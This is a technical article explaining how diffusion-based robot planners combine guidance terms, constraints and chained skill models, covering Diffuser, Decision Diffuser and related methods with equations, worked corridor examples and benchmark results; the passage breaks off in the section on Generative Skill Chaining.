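# Combining guidance terms and skill models in diffusion-based planning

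## How a diffusion planner works and what it means to combine terms

A diffusion planner is a machine-learning system that plans for a robot, or for anything else that acts over time, by starting from random numbers and removing noise in small steps until a coherent course of action remains. The technique comes from image generation, where diffusion models turn random static into pictures. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) applied it to planning with a system called Diffuser. Diffusion planners are attractive because users can change the task after training. Each denoising step follows a gradient (the direction in which some quantity rises fastest), and gradients can be added together, so an engineer can train one model on recorded behaviour and later add a gradient for a reward, a safety rule, or each short skill in a long job.

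Suppose a robot must fetch a box, carry it to a door across the room, and avoid a patch of wet floor in the middle. Its developers have recordings of it driving around the room, with and without a load, but none of this task.

### From noise to a plan

A trajectory is the sequence of states the robot passes through, together with the actions it takes. Janner and colleagues write it as an array with one column per timestep, where the upper rows hold the state and the lower rows the action. For example, if the state is four numbers for the positions of robot and box, and the action is three numbers for two wheel speeds and the grip, a plan of 100 timesteps is an array of 700 numbers. Diffuser fills in all the columns together, because the first turn of the wheels depends on where the robot has to finish. Some planners leave out the action rows. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion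 Composition* (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) plans only positions in its main maze tests and uses a second network to find the actions that follow the planned path.

Training starts by spoiling good data. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, use a noising rule that, for a trajectory $\tau$, reads

$$\tau^i = \sqrt{1-\sigma_i^2}\;\tau^0 + \sigma_i\,\epsilon .$$

Here $\tau^0$ is a recorded trajectory, $\epsilon$ is an array of the same shape containing independent Gaussian random numbers, and $\sigma_i$ rises from near 0 to near 1 as the noise level $i$ increases. When $\sigma_i$ is 0.1, the robot's route has a slight jitter; when it is near 1, nothing of the route is left. The index $i$ counts noise levels, not time in the trajectory, which runs along the array's columns. A neural network, the denoiser, takes the noisy array and the noise level and outputs an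 estimate $\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)$ of the added noise. Training minimizes the squared error of that estimate.

A good guess at the noise also shows where the data lie. The score is the gradient of the log-probability density at a given noise level, and it equals the guessed noise with its sign reversed and its scale changed:

$$\nabla \log p_i(\tau^i) \approx -\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,i)\,/\,\sigma_i .$$

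*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that following the score moves a sample toward more likely regions. The distribution at zero noise, before anyone adds a task, is the trajectory prior. It reflects how the robot moved in the recordings.

The same network also gives a one-step guess at the finished plan, the clean estimate:

$$\hat\tau^0 = \frac{\tau^i - \sigma_i\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,i)}{\sqrt{1-\sigma_i^2}} .$$

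This is the noising rule solved for $\tau^0$, with the guess in place of the true noise. Statisticians call it Tweedie's formula, and the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) gives the equivalent formula in terms of the score. The clean estimate approximates the average of all the clean trajectories that could have produced the noisy one, and an average can be a poor plan. Suppose half the recordings pass the wet patch on the left and half on the right. Each route is a mode, a separate region of high probability. A very noisy plan is compatible with both, so its clean estimate runs straight through the water. As the noise falls, the sample settles on one side and the estimate moves there too.

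To make a plan, Diffuser fills the array with pure noise and works down through the noise levels. At each level, the network computes the mean of a slightly cleaner array, a guidance term shifts that mean, and the sampler draws a new array around the shifted mean. The program then overwrites the state in the first column with the robot's current state, since every plan has to begin where the robot is. Overwriting the state in the last column with one at the door makes the plan end there. Janner and colleagues call this inpainting, after the practice of filling in missing parts of a picture.

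The robot then executes only the first action, observes where it has ended up, and plans again from there. If the box slips, the next plan starts from the box's new position. Planning from scratch at every step is slow, so Janner and colleagues also tried adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising from there, while Luo and colleagues replan only when the robot has strayed from its plan by more than a set distance.

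### Energies and products of experts

A second vocabulary makes combination easier to see. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, attach to every configuration $\tau$ a single number, its energy $E(\tau)$, and define

$$p(\tau) = \exp(-E(\tau))\,/\,Z .$$

Plausible trajectories have low energy. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would require integrating over every possible array of 700 numbers. Sampling does not need $Z$ because it uses the score, $-\nabla E$, which does not contain $Z$ since the gradient of a constant is zero.

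Geoffrey Hinton's *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002) proposed combining several models of the same data, which he called experts, by multiplying their distributions and rescaling the result. The more familiar mixture takes a weighted average of the distributions, and in high dimensions it cannot be sharper than its members. A product can be sharper than its experts because each may constrain different dimensions. Hinton gave the example of language, where one expert could ensure that tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree. An expert can give high probability to some bad candidates, provided the other experts don't favor the same ones. However, Hinton noted that samples from the product are hard to generate.

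For the robot, one expert is the trajectory prior, which gives low probability to a plan in which the box floats. Another gives low probability to plans that end away from the door, and another to plans that cross the water. Multiplying two densities and taking logarithms gives

$$\log q(\tau) = \log p_1(\tau) + \log p_2(\tau) - \log Z ,$$

and taking gradients removes the last term, so the score of the product is the sum of the scores. A composed score is such a sum, usually with a weight on each term.

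A one-dimensional example shows the consequences. Let $x$ be the place along a corridor, in metres, where the robot stops. Suppose the recordings follow a Gaussian centred on 2 and the door term is a Gaussian centred on 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. Their scores, $-(x-2)$ and $-(x-6)$, add up to $-2(x-4)$, which is the score of a Gaussian centred on 4 with half the variance. The product is sharper than either expert, as expected from Hinton's argument, but its centre is two standard deviations from both of theirs. The recordings contain little there, and the robot stops short of the door. Tripling the weight on the door term moves the centre to 5 metres, but no finite weight moves it all the way to 6.

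All of this holds for clean trajectories. But Du and colleagues showed that once noise is added, the sum of the separate scores is generally not the score of the noised product.

### Two forms of guidance

Guidance, in its basic form, is a product of two experts, the trajectory prior and a term for some desired property $y$. Bayes' rule gives the sum directly:

$$\nabla \log p(\tau \mid y) = \nabla \log p(\tau) + \lambda\,\nabla \log p(y \mid \tau), \qquad \lambda = 1 .$$

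In practice people often set the guidance scale $\lambda$ above 1, which makes $y$ count for more than Bayes' rule allows.

The last term can be obtained by training a separate predictor of $y$ and differentiating it, which image researchers call classifier guidance. At each denoising step, the sampler scales the predictor's gradient by $\lambda$ and the step's variance, then adds it to the step's mean. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, contains a proof that this shift is correct to first order when the noise steps are small. Diffuser uses this method for reward. Janner and colleagues let $y$ stand for "every step of this trajectory is optimal" and set the probability that a step is optimal to the exponential of its reward. The log-probability that the whole trajectory is optimal is then its total reward, and the guidance term is the gradient of a network that predicts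 total reward from noisy trajectories. Two rewards can be combined by adding their gradients.

Classifier-free guidance needs no separate predictor. The denoiser learns to work both with $y$ as an extra input and without it, and the sampler uses the difference between the two noise predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i) + \lambda\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i \mid y) - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\big] .$$

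By Bayes' rule, the bracket is proportional to the gradient of a predictor that does not need to be trained. Decision Diffuser, a planner that soon followed Diffuser, works this way. With several conditions, such as "ends at the door" and "stays dry", the sampler adds one bracket for each and counts the trajectory prior once. Dai and Du show that this is correct when the conditions are independent given the trajectory, as they are whenever the trajectory alone determines whether each condition holds.

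The choice between the two forms is partly practical. Du and colleagues point out that a separate predictor takes little compute to train and can be added to an existing model at any time, whereas classifier-free guidance requires the builder to know in advance which properties users will ask for.

### Objectives, constraints and segments

People use the word "composition" for three operations that have the same algebra and go wrong in different ways.

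Objectives apply to the whole trajectory and can be met to varying degrees. For example, the robot should finish near the door, take a short route and not jolt the box. Each objective contributes a gradient over all the columns, and the user usually wants a compromise between them, such as a slightly longer route that keeps the box steadier.

Constraints, such as a rule that the robot must not cross the wet floor, also apply to the whole trajectory, but each is either satisfied or violated. Dai and Du represent such a rule as an energy that is zero for allowed configurations and a large constant for all others. This energy is flat on both sides of the boundary, so it has no useful gradient. Engineers can replace it with a cost that rises as the route nears the water, and add the cost's weighted gradient to the score. Other terms can outweigh this penalty term, just as the recordings held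 the robot back from the door in the corridor. Hard enforcement instead changes the sampler so that its output must satisfy the rule. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) distinguishes guidance from such methods, which include reflecting the sample back whenever it reaches the boundary of the allowed region. Inpainting the first column is a simple case of hard enforcement, since it forces the plan to start where the robot stands.

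Segments follow one another in time, and each term covers only some of the columns. Suppose the makers have only short recordings, some of the robot driving to a box and others of it carrying one. A model trained on these could generate the errand as three segments, covering timesteps 1 to 40, 31 to 70 and 61 to 100. Neighbouring segments overlap by ten timesteps and must match there. In the formula of Luo and colleagues, the first segment depends on the start and the second segment, the last depends on the goal and the segment before it, and every segment in between depends only on its two neighbours. The position of the door therefore affects the first segment indirectly, through the segments between, over many denoising steps. Assembling a plan from parts of different recordings, when no single recording contains the whole plan, is called stitching. The typical failure, which is specific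 to segments, is mode-averaging. If one segment heads left of the puddle and the next continues on the right, averaging their overlap can put the robot in the water.

### The OGBench stitch datasets

Most tests of stitching in this field use *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for agents that must learn to reach any state from any other using only a fixed set of recordings. Its mazes come in medium, large and giant sizes, and the agent is a moving point, a four-legged "ant" or a simulated humanoid. In the datasets labelled "stitch", each trajectory covers at most four cells of the maze. Each point or ant dataset contains 5,000 trajectories of 200 timesteps, a million steps in all. The humanoid trajectories last 400 steps.

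Testing uses five fixed pairs of start and goal in each maze, with small random shifts, and the score is the share of attempts in which the agent reaches the goal. Luo and colleagues say a successful route can be as long as 30 cells, and Park and colleagues say an agent may have to join up to eight pieces. No training piece runs from a test start to a test goal, and the data do not mark which piece continues which. But the pieces begin and end all over the maze, so a long test route is made up of short moves through places that the data cover well.

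Another environment, AntSoccer, is closer to the example of the robot and its box. Each recording shows the ant either walking through the maze without a ball or dribbling a ball that is already beside it, but to succeed the ant has to walk to the ball and then take it to the goal. Researchers still use the stitch datasets, and *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes them among its maze tests. They are little help with the wet floor, because success in these environments depends only on the distance between the agent, or the ball, and the goal.

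### Two disputed questions

Combining terms may let a planner reach goals that its training data doesn't include. Janner and colleagues originally presented Diffuser as able to plan for rewards that were absent from its training and to join familiar stretches of movement into new routes. Luo and colleagues are more sceptical about models of whole trajectories. They think such models produce only plans whose starts and goals resemble past ones, so they chain segments instead. Composition can reduce the data needed. If a task has three conditions with ten possible values each, a single model needs data on enough of the 1,000 combinations, while a composed one needs data on 30 separate values. Dai and Du add that every component must be accurate where the combination puts its probability, and that region, such as the stretch around 4 metres in the corridor example, may contain few training examples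 for any of them.

The other dispute is whether an added constraint term reliably restrains the plan or trades off against reward in ways its designer cannot predict. Separately trained energies have no common scale, as Dai and Du note, so someone has to choose the weights when the planner runs. In the corridor example, tripling the weight moved the robot by one metre, which anyone can calculate for two Gaussians of known width. There is no such calculation for a wet-floor penalty combined with a learned prior over 700 numbers and a reward for reaching the door quickly.

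## The case for reaching new goals by adding guidance terms

The argument that one trained planner can serve many tasks starts from one line of mathematics. Janner and colleagues draw Diffuser's plans from

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,h(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory prior and $h(\tau)$ is any function with large values on the plans the user wants. This is a product of experts in which only $h$ depends on the task, so a new task needs a new $h$ but no retraining of the diffusion model. If someone later asks for gentler driving, an engineer multiplies in a second factor that is small for fast plans.

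### One guided step

Exact sampling from this product is impractical, so Diffuser approximates it at each noise level. The network proposes a slightly cleaner plan, drawn from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma_i$. Multiplying that Gaussian by $h$ would generally spoil its shape. If $h$ is smooth, though, its logarithm is nearly a straight line close to $\mu$:

$$\log h(\tau) \approx \log h(\mu) + g\cdot(\tau-\mu), \qquad g = \nabla \log h(\mu).$$

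Adding this linear task term to the Gaussian's log-density and completing the square shifts the mean from $\mu$ to $\mu + \Sigma_i\, g$ and leaves the variance unchanged.

Diffuser computes $g$ from the network that predicts total reward, evaluated at $\mu$, and multiplies the shift by a scale. Because $\Sigma_i$ shrinks as the noise falls, the reward influences the rough shape of the route more than its details. Bayes' rule gives a scale of 1, but Janner and colleagues used 0.1 for nearly all tasks and 0.0001 for one hopping-robot dataset.

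A planner can combine two rewards by adding their gradients, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As with any composed score, the addition is exact only for noise-free plans. On noisy plans it introduces an error, in addition to the errors from the straight-line approximation and from the networks that supply the gradients.

In the Diffuser paper, Janner and colleagues tested the same trained model in a set of mazes with a fixed goal and with a goal that changed in every attempt. On a scale where 100 matches a reference expert, Diffuser averaged 119.5 with the fixed goal and 129.4 with changing goals. IQL, a reinforcement learning method that learns how valuable each state is, fell from 47.0 to 16.9. These results support reusing one model for new goals, but not adding gradients, because the program set each goal by overwriting the last state of the plan. The training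 recordings also came from a controller that drove between randomly chosen places, so they covered the mazes well.

The other test, which did use gradients, had a simulated robot arm stack four blocks. Janner and colleagues used one Diffuser, trained on 10,000 demonstrations, for three tasks. It scored 58.7 out of 100 without guidance when it could build a tower in any order. For building a tower in a specified order and for matching a given arrangement, they combined two guides: a classifier, trained on the demonstrations, that recognised when block A stood on block B, and a hand-written penalty for plans in which the arm did not touch block A during the first 64 of 128 timesteps. The guided planner scored 45.6 on the specified order and 58.9 on the arrangement, while two reinforcement learning methods scored zero on both. Its scores were therefore about 13 points below the unguided score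 on one task and level with it on the other. This is a good result given that the guides, not the model, defined both tasks, although the robot still failed about half the time.

Fang, Garrett and colleagues (2023), in *DiMSam*, chose classifier guidance because they wanted to add constraints after training. Their diffusion model generates pushing motions for a robot and a microwave door. Adding the gradient of a classifier that recognises a closed door produces pushes that end with the door closed. For longer jobs, such as opening the microwave, picking up a block and putting it inside, they combine summed gradients with a conventional task planner, which chooses the sequence of actions and discards samples that break a constraint, for example by hitting an obstacle.

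### Combining labels by Bayes' rule

Decision Diffuser does not use separate classifiers. In *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) trained it on trajectories that each had one label, such as a constraint the trajectory satisfied or a skill it demonstrated. They hid the label a quarter of the time. The model generates only states, and a second network produces the actions.

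To ask for several labels at once, Ajay and colleagues need the distribution of trajectories given $y_1,\dots,y_n$ together, and no training example carries more than one. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\tau \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) \propto p(\tau)\,p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid \tau).$$

The assumption enters at the next step. If the labels are conditionally independent given the trajectory, the last factor splits into a product of terms $p(y_j \mid \tau)$. Applying Bayes' rule to each term separately gives $p(y_j \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid y_j)/p(\tau)$, and so

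$$p(\tau \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) \propto p(\tau)\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{p(\tau \mid y_j)}{p(\tau)}.$$

Every distribution on the right is one that the network has learned. Taking logarithms and gradients, and converting scores to noise predictions, yields the rule that Decision Diffuser uses:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,i) + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,i \mid y_j) - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,i)\big].$$

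Ajay and colleagues state the independence assumption in two ways. In the main text, they assume the labels are independent given the clean trajectory, but in the appendix, where they carry out the derivation, they assume independence given the noisy one. The first version holds because a finished plan determines both whether it ends at the door and whether it stays dry. The second can fail. Suppose most recorded routes to the door cross the puddle. When a plan is still so noisy that its route is unclear, learning that it ends at the door makes it less likely to stay dry. The labels are then dependent, and the sum is only an approximation at that noise level. Du and colleagues found this problem with adding scores of noisy samples.

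Ajay and colleagues report that the assumption need not hold strictly in practice, provided some trajectory satisfies all the conditions. When none does, they found the planner produces incoherent behaviour. They also say the data must contain varied demonstrations of each condition, as well as transitions between states that resemble those in the combined plan. Without such transitions, the second network chooses wrong actions.

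### Scales above 1, and conditions with "not"

Ajay and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 1.2 and 1.8, depending on the task. The corresponding density is $p(\tau)\prod_j p(y_j \mid \tau)^{\lambda}$. A larger $\lambda$ more strongly favors plans that clearly fit the label over plans that might. The exponent has no effect on a finished plan with a yes-or-no constraint, because the probability is then 0 or 1, and any positive power leaves it unchanged. It matters while the plan is noisy and the probability lies between 0 and 1.

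In the rule for $\hat\epsilon$, the trajectory prior has a total weight of $1 - n\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1.8$, that is $-0.8$ for one label and $-2.6$ for two, so the sampler moves away from what is common across all the recordings. Suppose the robot's recorded stopping places in the corridor average 4 metres with a standard deviation of 2, and those labelled "near the door" average 5 metres with a standard deviation of 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the formula returns the distribution of the labelled recordings. At $\lambda = 1.8$ it returns a Gaussian centred on 5.125 metres with a standard deviation of 0.79. The plans vary less than the labelled recordings, and their average lies beyond the labelled average.

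To exclude a condition, Ajay and colleagues subtract its bracket instead of adding it. At $\lambda = 1$ this divides the density by $p(y_j \mid \tau)$, whereas literal negation would multiply it by $1 - p(y_j \mid \tau)$. If two plans have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 of having the unwanted property, literal negation treats them almost alike, with factors of 0.9 and 0.99, while subtraction gives them factors of 10 and 100. A plan that certainly has the property gets a factor of 1 instead of 0, so subtraction discourages the property without forbidding it.

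Ajay and colleagues demonstrated negation on video but reported no success rate. They asked for block $i$ above block $j$ and block $j$ not above block $i$. The second condition follows from the first, so the planner could have satisfied the request without the negated term. Decision Diffuser does not support "or", because the score of a mixture depends on how probable the plan is under each member, and the model does not compute those probabilities.

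### Stacking blocks under several constraints

In a small demonstration, Ajay and colleagues trained the planner on 1,000 trajectories of a robot moving on a plane, each ending either inside a circle of radius 1 or outside a circle of radius 0.7. Given both constraints, the planner produced trajectories that ended between the circles 91.3% of the time, compared with 100% for either constraint alone. The ring between the circles covers 51% of the larger circle's area. If the recorded end points were spread evenly inside that circle, about half of the plans generated with only its label would already have met both constraints, and combining them would have raised the success rate from about 50% to 91.3%.

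In the more demanding test, which used the block-stacking robot, Ajay and colleagues trained their model on 10,000 expert demonstrations, each labelled with one constraint of the form "block $i$ is higher than block $j$". They then asked it to satisfy either one such constraint or a group of them that put three of the four blocks in order. In "stacking" the goal was a single tower of four, and in "rearrangement" the blocks could end up in two towers. The success rates below are percentages over five random seeds, with standard errors of 3.1 (3.4 for Diffuser on rearrangement).

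| Request | Diffuser | Decision Diffuser |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint, stacking | 45.6 | 58.0 |
| One constraint, rearrangement | 58.9 | 62.7 |
| Group of constraints, stacking | not reported | 60.3 |
| Group of constraints, rearrangement | not reported | 67.2 |

Groups of constraints did slightly better than single constraints, but the differences of 2.3 and 4.5 points are about as large as their standard errors. If adding terms had badly damaged the plans, the groups should have done worse. This is the paper's best evidence that composition works.

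It is less clear what the result shows about new goals. According to the appendix, every demonstration stacked all four blocks into one tower, which fixes the order of all six pairs of blocks, whichever pair the label names. The combination of labels was new to the network, but the data may well have included towers with any three blocks in the requested order. Rearrangement is the better test, because two separate towers differ from anything in the demonstrations. The missing figures also limit the comparison with Diffuser, which can add gradients too. The scores in its column equal the ones Janner and colleagues had published for their two-guide version, so the table cannot show which way of combining terms works better for groups.

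### Two gaits at once

Ajay and colleagues also tried to combine skills. They recorded 2,500 demonstrations each of a simulated four-legged robot bounding, pacing and trotting. In a bound, the front legs move together and then the hind legs, while in a pace, the two legs on one side move together. They trained a model on these separate gaits, then added the guidance terms for two gaits to control the robot. They also trained a classifier to identify the gait from ten consecutive states, and applied it to 1,000 trajectories for each request.

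The classifier detected bounding 98.2% of the time when only bounding was requested, and pacing 97.7% of the time when only pacing was requested. When both were requested, the paper's table gives 60.1% bounding, 38.5% pacing and 1.4% trotting, but its text swaps the first two figures. Either way, the robot used both gaits and almost never trotted. Plots of the classifier's output show switches between gaits within single runs, and one illustrated run begins with a bound and ends with a pace. Adding the network's outputs produced this mix, but feeding it the sum of the two labels failed to produce any gait, because it had never been trained on such an input.

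A product of experts should behave differently. It requires plans to be probable as both bounding and pacing, and a robot cannot do both at the same moment. If the two sets of plans do not overlap, the product is zero everywhere and there is no distribution to sample. If each gait is a Gaussian with tails that reach the other, the calculation resembles the one for the corridor. With the plan divided into $n$ short stretches and the gaits $d$ standard deviations apart in each, a plan that moves the legs halfway between the gaits throughout has a squared distance of $nd^2/4$ from either gait, while a plan that bounds half the time and paces the other half has a squared distance of $nd^2/2$. The halfway plan is therefore more probable under both experts, and dividing by the trajectory prior does not change that ranking. The strict product thus predicts a blurred gait throughout the plan.

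Ajay and colleagues do not explain why the robot alternates instead, but the planner's design suggests two possible reasons. First, Decision Diffuser borrows its network from Diffuser, where each denoising step mainly makes nearby timesteps consistent with each other. The same property let Diffuser join straight recorded paths into a V-shaped one. One stretch of a plan can use bounding and another pacing if the change between them is smooth, and within a stretch, a network trained only on real gaits will probably turn a half-formed movement into one of them. Second, the robot replans at every step. A plan covers 56 timesteps, a run can last 250, and each new plan has to agree only with the last 20 observed states. A run can therefore start with one gait and continue with another even if every plan keeps to one.

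The robot thus ran in ways that were in none of its recordings, which supports adding guidance terms. But the user asked for two skills and got some of each, in an order nobody chose. This would not work for the errand with the box, because the robot has to reach the box before it can carry it.

### More constraints than in training

Later planners summed terms for a more modest purpose, to handle more constraints of a familiar kind. In *Compositional Diffusion-Based Continuous Constraint Solvers*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2023) built Diffusion-CCSP, which generates object positions instead of trajectories. Each type of constraint, such as "no collision" or "close to", has its own noise-predicting module, which takes as input only the objects the constraint applies to. Four objects need six no-collision terms, one per pair, and five objects need ten, so a larger problem uses more copies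 of terms the model already has.

Yang and colleagues trained the program on 30,000 solved problems of packing two to four triangles into a square tray. With six triangles, it still solved 60 to 80% of the problems within ten attempts. In another task, a robot arm packed household objects into a box. The training problems had three to five objects, and the program could also pack six. On this task it did much better than random sampling with rejection, and better than StructDiffusion, a single network that processes all the objects together. But on the triangles, StructDiffusion performed about as well overall and did better on problems larger than those in training. Separate terms are one way to generalise to more objects, but a single network that models relations between pairs of objects can sometimes do it too.

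Diffusion-CCSP is also weaker evidence that terms can be combined freely than its formula suggests. Yang and colleagues write the method as a sum of energies and say that one could train the modules separately. In their experiments, they trained all the modules together, on problems that already contained many constraints, so that the combined output matched the noise. Their code averages the modules' outputs for each object and passes the average through a shared decoder. They gave every constraint a weight of 1, and suggest that this worked partly because joint training had taught the modules to work in combination. Someone who adds a separately trained safety term to a finished planner can't rely on joint training to make the terms work together.

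Some constraints were also much harder to satisfy than others. In 4,000 runs on problems with two to four shapes, the failure rate was highest for constraints that allow only a small region, such as vertical alignment. Those constraints also had the least training data, so it is hard to tell whether the small region or the lack of data caused the failures. Yang and colleagues got better results than standard denoising by taking extra correction steps at each noise level, but this took 0.06 to 0.19 seconds per problem instead of 0.01 to 0.04.

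*Potential Based Diffusion Motion Planning* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest measurements. Roboticists have long used potentials, functions that are low at the goal and high near obstacles, because they can account for another obstacle by adding another potential. But a robot following the slope can get stuck at a low point that isn't the goal. The paper replaces the hand-made potential with an energy over whole trajectories, which a diffusion model learns from solved planning problems. The model takes the obstacles as input. If it was trained on scenes with six obstacles and a new scene has ten, the program divides the ten into groups of a size the model was trained on, computes the gradient of the energy for each group, and adds the gradients.

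They compared this with two alternatives in a two-dimensional maze with randomly placed blocks. One was a model trained on six obstacles and then given all the obstacles at once. The other was a model trained on every number of obstacles in the test. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Obstacles in the test | Trained on six, given all at once | Trained on six, terms added | Trained on all numbers |
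|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 85.2 | 98.8 | 99.9 |

With twelve obstacles, the success rate of the model that received them all at once fell to 64.0%. Adding terms helped more on a harder problem, with two robot arms side by side and 14 joints in total. After training on five obstacles, the planner with added terms solved 87.8% of problems with nine, against 58.1% for the model that received all nine at once. BIT*, a conventional search algorithm, solved 44.0% with a five-second limit. Luo, Sun and colleagues also added together two separately trained models, one trained on small blocks and one on large blocks. The combination solved 98.9% of problems in scenes with both kinds.

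The program generates up to 20 candidate plans, checks them for collisions and keeps one that passes, so a success rate of 98.9% does not mean that 98.9% of individual plans avoided the obstacles. For the robot arms, it also tries to repair plans that fail. In the maze, the planner with added terms needed an average of 97 collision checks per problem with six obstacles and 308 with ten. The model trained on all numbers of obstacles needed 141 with ten. The added terms therefore made good plans common enough for a checker to find one, but direct training, which needs data for every combination, still gave better plans.

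Luo, Sun and colleagues also prove that adding their energies is correct if the training data are spread evenly over all trajectories that avoid a given set of obstacles. The density is then constant on those trajectories and zero elsewhere, so multiplying two such densities gives a constant density on the trajectories that avoid both sets, as intended. Unlike Decision Diffuser, they don't need to divide by the trajectory prior, because dividing by a constant changes nothing. But their training data came from BIT*, which looks for short paths and isn't designed to cover the possible trajectories evenly. They describe the sum as an approximation when the condition fails. The proof also covers only clean trajectories, so it doesn't solve the problem of adding scores at higher noise levels.

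### What later work changed

Planners still add noise predictions in this way. *ComposableNav* (2025) first trains a model on general movement among moving obstacles, then uses reinforcement learning to specialise copies of it for six basic instructions. Summing the copies' noise predictions let real robots follow combinations of instructions that were not in the training data. For more complex instructions, *ComposableNav* suggests more advanced sampling methods, which implies that plain addition may not be enough as the number of terms grows.

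Recent tests use a stricter definition of a new task. In *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (2026), each simulated scene has $N$ starting states and $N$ goals, which makes $N^2$ possible tasks, and the training data contain demonstrations for only $N$ of them. The remaining pairs are therefore certain to be new, whereas some of the towers in Decision Diffuser's test may not have been. The benchmark is based on the idea that a capable planner should manage the new pairs if the demonstrations cover every fragment they require. This is a narrower claim than the original one that Diffuser could plan for any reward. It also moves the difficulty from adding objectives for one plan to joining pieces of several. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) identifies mode-averaging as a separate failure in joining these pieces.

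## The case for reaching distant goals by chaining short skill models

Guidance terms help a planner choose among the plans its model can generate, so they are of little use when the model cannot generate a long enough plan. Chaining short segments can get around this limit because the present state usually contains everything about the past that affects the future. When the fetching robot stands in the doorway holding the box, its route to the box does not affect how it should cross the next room.

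### Multiplying segments and dividing by shared states

Consider a plan of five states, $x_1$ to $x_5$, built from two segments of three states that share $x_3$. The rules of probability give

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_5) = p(x_1,x_2,x_3)\;p(x_4,x_5 \mid x_1,x_2,x_3).$$

If $x_3$ contains everything about the past that matters, the last factor equals $p(x_4,x_5 \mid x_3)$, which is $p(x_3,x_4,x_5)/p(x_3)$. Writing $x_{1:3}$ for the first three states and $x_{3:5}$ for the last three, the plan's density is then

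$$p(x_1,\dots,x_5) = \frac{p(x_{1:3})\;p(x_{3:5})}{p(x_3)}.$$

A model can learn every density on the right from short recordings. *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* (Mishra, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and extends it to longer chains by multiplying all the segment densities and dividing once by the density of each shared state. Statisticians call this the Bethe approximation. *DiffCollage* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) applies it to diffusion models to make long images from square ones, and notes that it is exact when the pieces do not form a loop.

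Dividing by $p(x_3)$ prevents double counting. Suppose $x_3$ is the point where the robot passes from one room to the next, and 80% of the recorded segments use the left doorway and 20% the right. Both segment densities include this preference, so multiplying them counts it twice and raises the odds in favour of the left doorway from 4:1 to 16:1. The division restores the original odds.

The formula depends on a good description of the state. If $x_3$ gave the robot's position but not whether it held the box, the chain could join a segment where the robot drives empty-handed to one where it carries the box.

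Taking logarithms and gradients turns the division into a subtraction. The first segment's model alone supplies the score for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the second segment's model alone supplies it for $x_4$ and $x_5$. At the shared state the score is

$$s_1 + s_2 - s,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ come from the two segment models and $s$ is the score of $x_3$ on its own. Zhang and colleagues estimate $s$ with a diffusion model too. Robot planners often approximate it by the average $\tfrac12(s_1+s_2)$, in which case the expression becomes

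$$s_1 + s_2 - \tfrac12(s_1+s_2) = \tfrac12(s_1+s_2).$$

At each noise level, the program runs the model on every segment, averages the two predictions wherever segments overlap, and leaves the other predictions unchanged. The same model can produce a chain of any length.

Averaging makes the joints looser than they should be. Suppose each position along a corridor has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the next position. With $x_2$ and $x_4$ held fixed, the exact rule gives $x_3$ a variance of about 0.105, while the averaged rule gives it a variance of 0.19. The factorisation also holds only for noise-free plans. *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* proves that added noise generally breaks it.

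The alternative to chaining is to generate one segment at a time, each continuing from the end of the last. Zhang and colleagues point out that later segments then cannot influence earlier ones, and that errors accumulate because the model learned to continue from real data but has to continue from generated segments. Denoising all the segments together means the door at the end of the errand can affect where the robot goes at the start.

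### Generative Skill Chaining

The influence of later steps on earlier ones matters most when a robot handles objects. *Generative Skill Chaining* (Mishra, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduces GSC, a planner for a robot arm that works with boxes, a rack and a hook. The arm has four skills: pick, place, push and pull. Each skill has its own diffusion model, which jointly generates the state before the skill, the action, and the state after it. The state lists the position, orientation and size of every object. The action is only four numbers, which for a push are the two coordinates where the hook goes down, its angle, and the distance it moves. A segment in GSC is therefore one use of a skill, and a ready-made routine turns the four numbers into movement. Mishra and colleagues trained the models on about 5,000 successful transitions, collected by trying random actions in a simulator.

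A person or a separate program must supply the order of the skills, such as "pick up the box, place it, pick up the hook, push the box under the rack". GSC then finds actions that make this order work. The difficult choice is where to place the box, because the hook must reach it two steps later.

Let $q_1$ be the density that the first skill's model has learned and $q_2$ that of the second. The two models generally disagree about the shared state $s_1$, since $q_1(s_1)$ describes where the first skill tends to end and $q_2(s_1)$ where the second tends to begin. The chain formula therefore has two versions:

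$$\frac{q_1(s_0,a_0,s_1)\,q_2(s_1,a_1,s_2)}{q_2(s_1)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{q_1(s_0,a_0,s_1)\,q_2(s_1,a_1,s_2)}{q_1(s_1)}.$$

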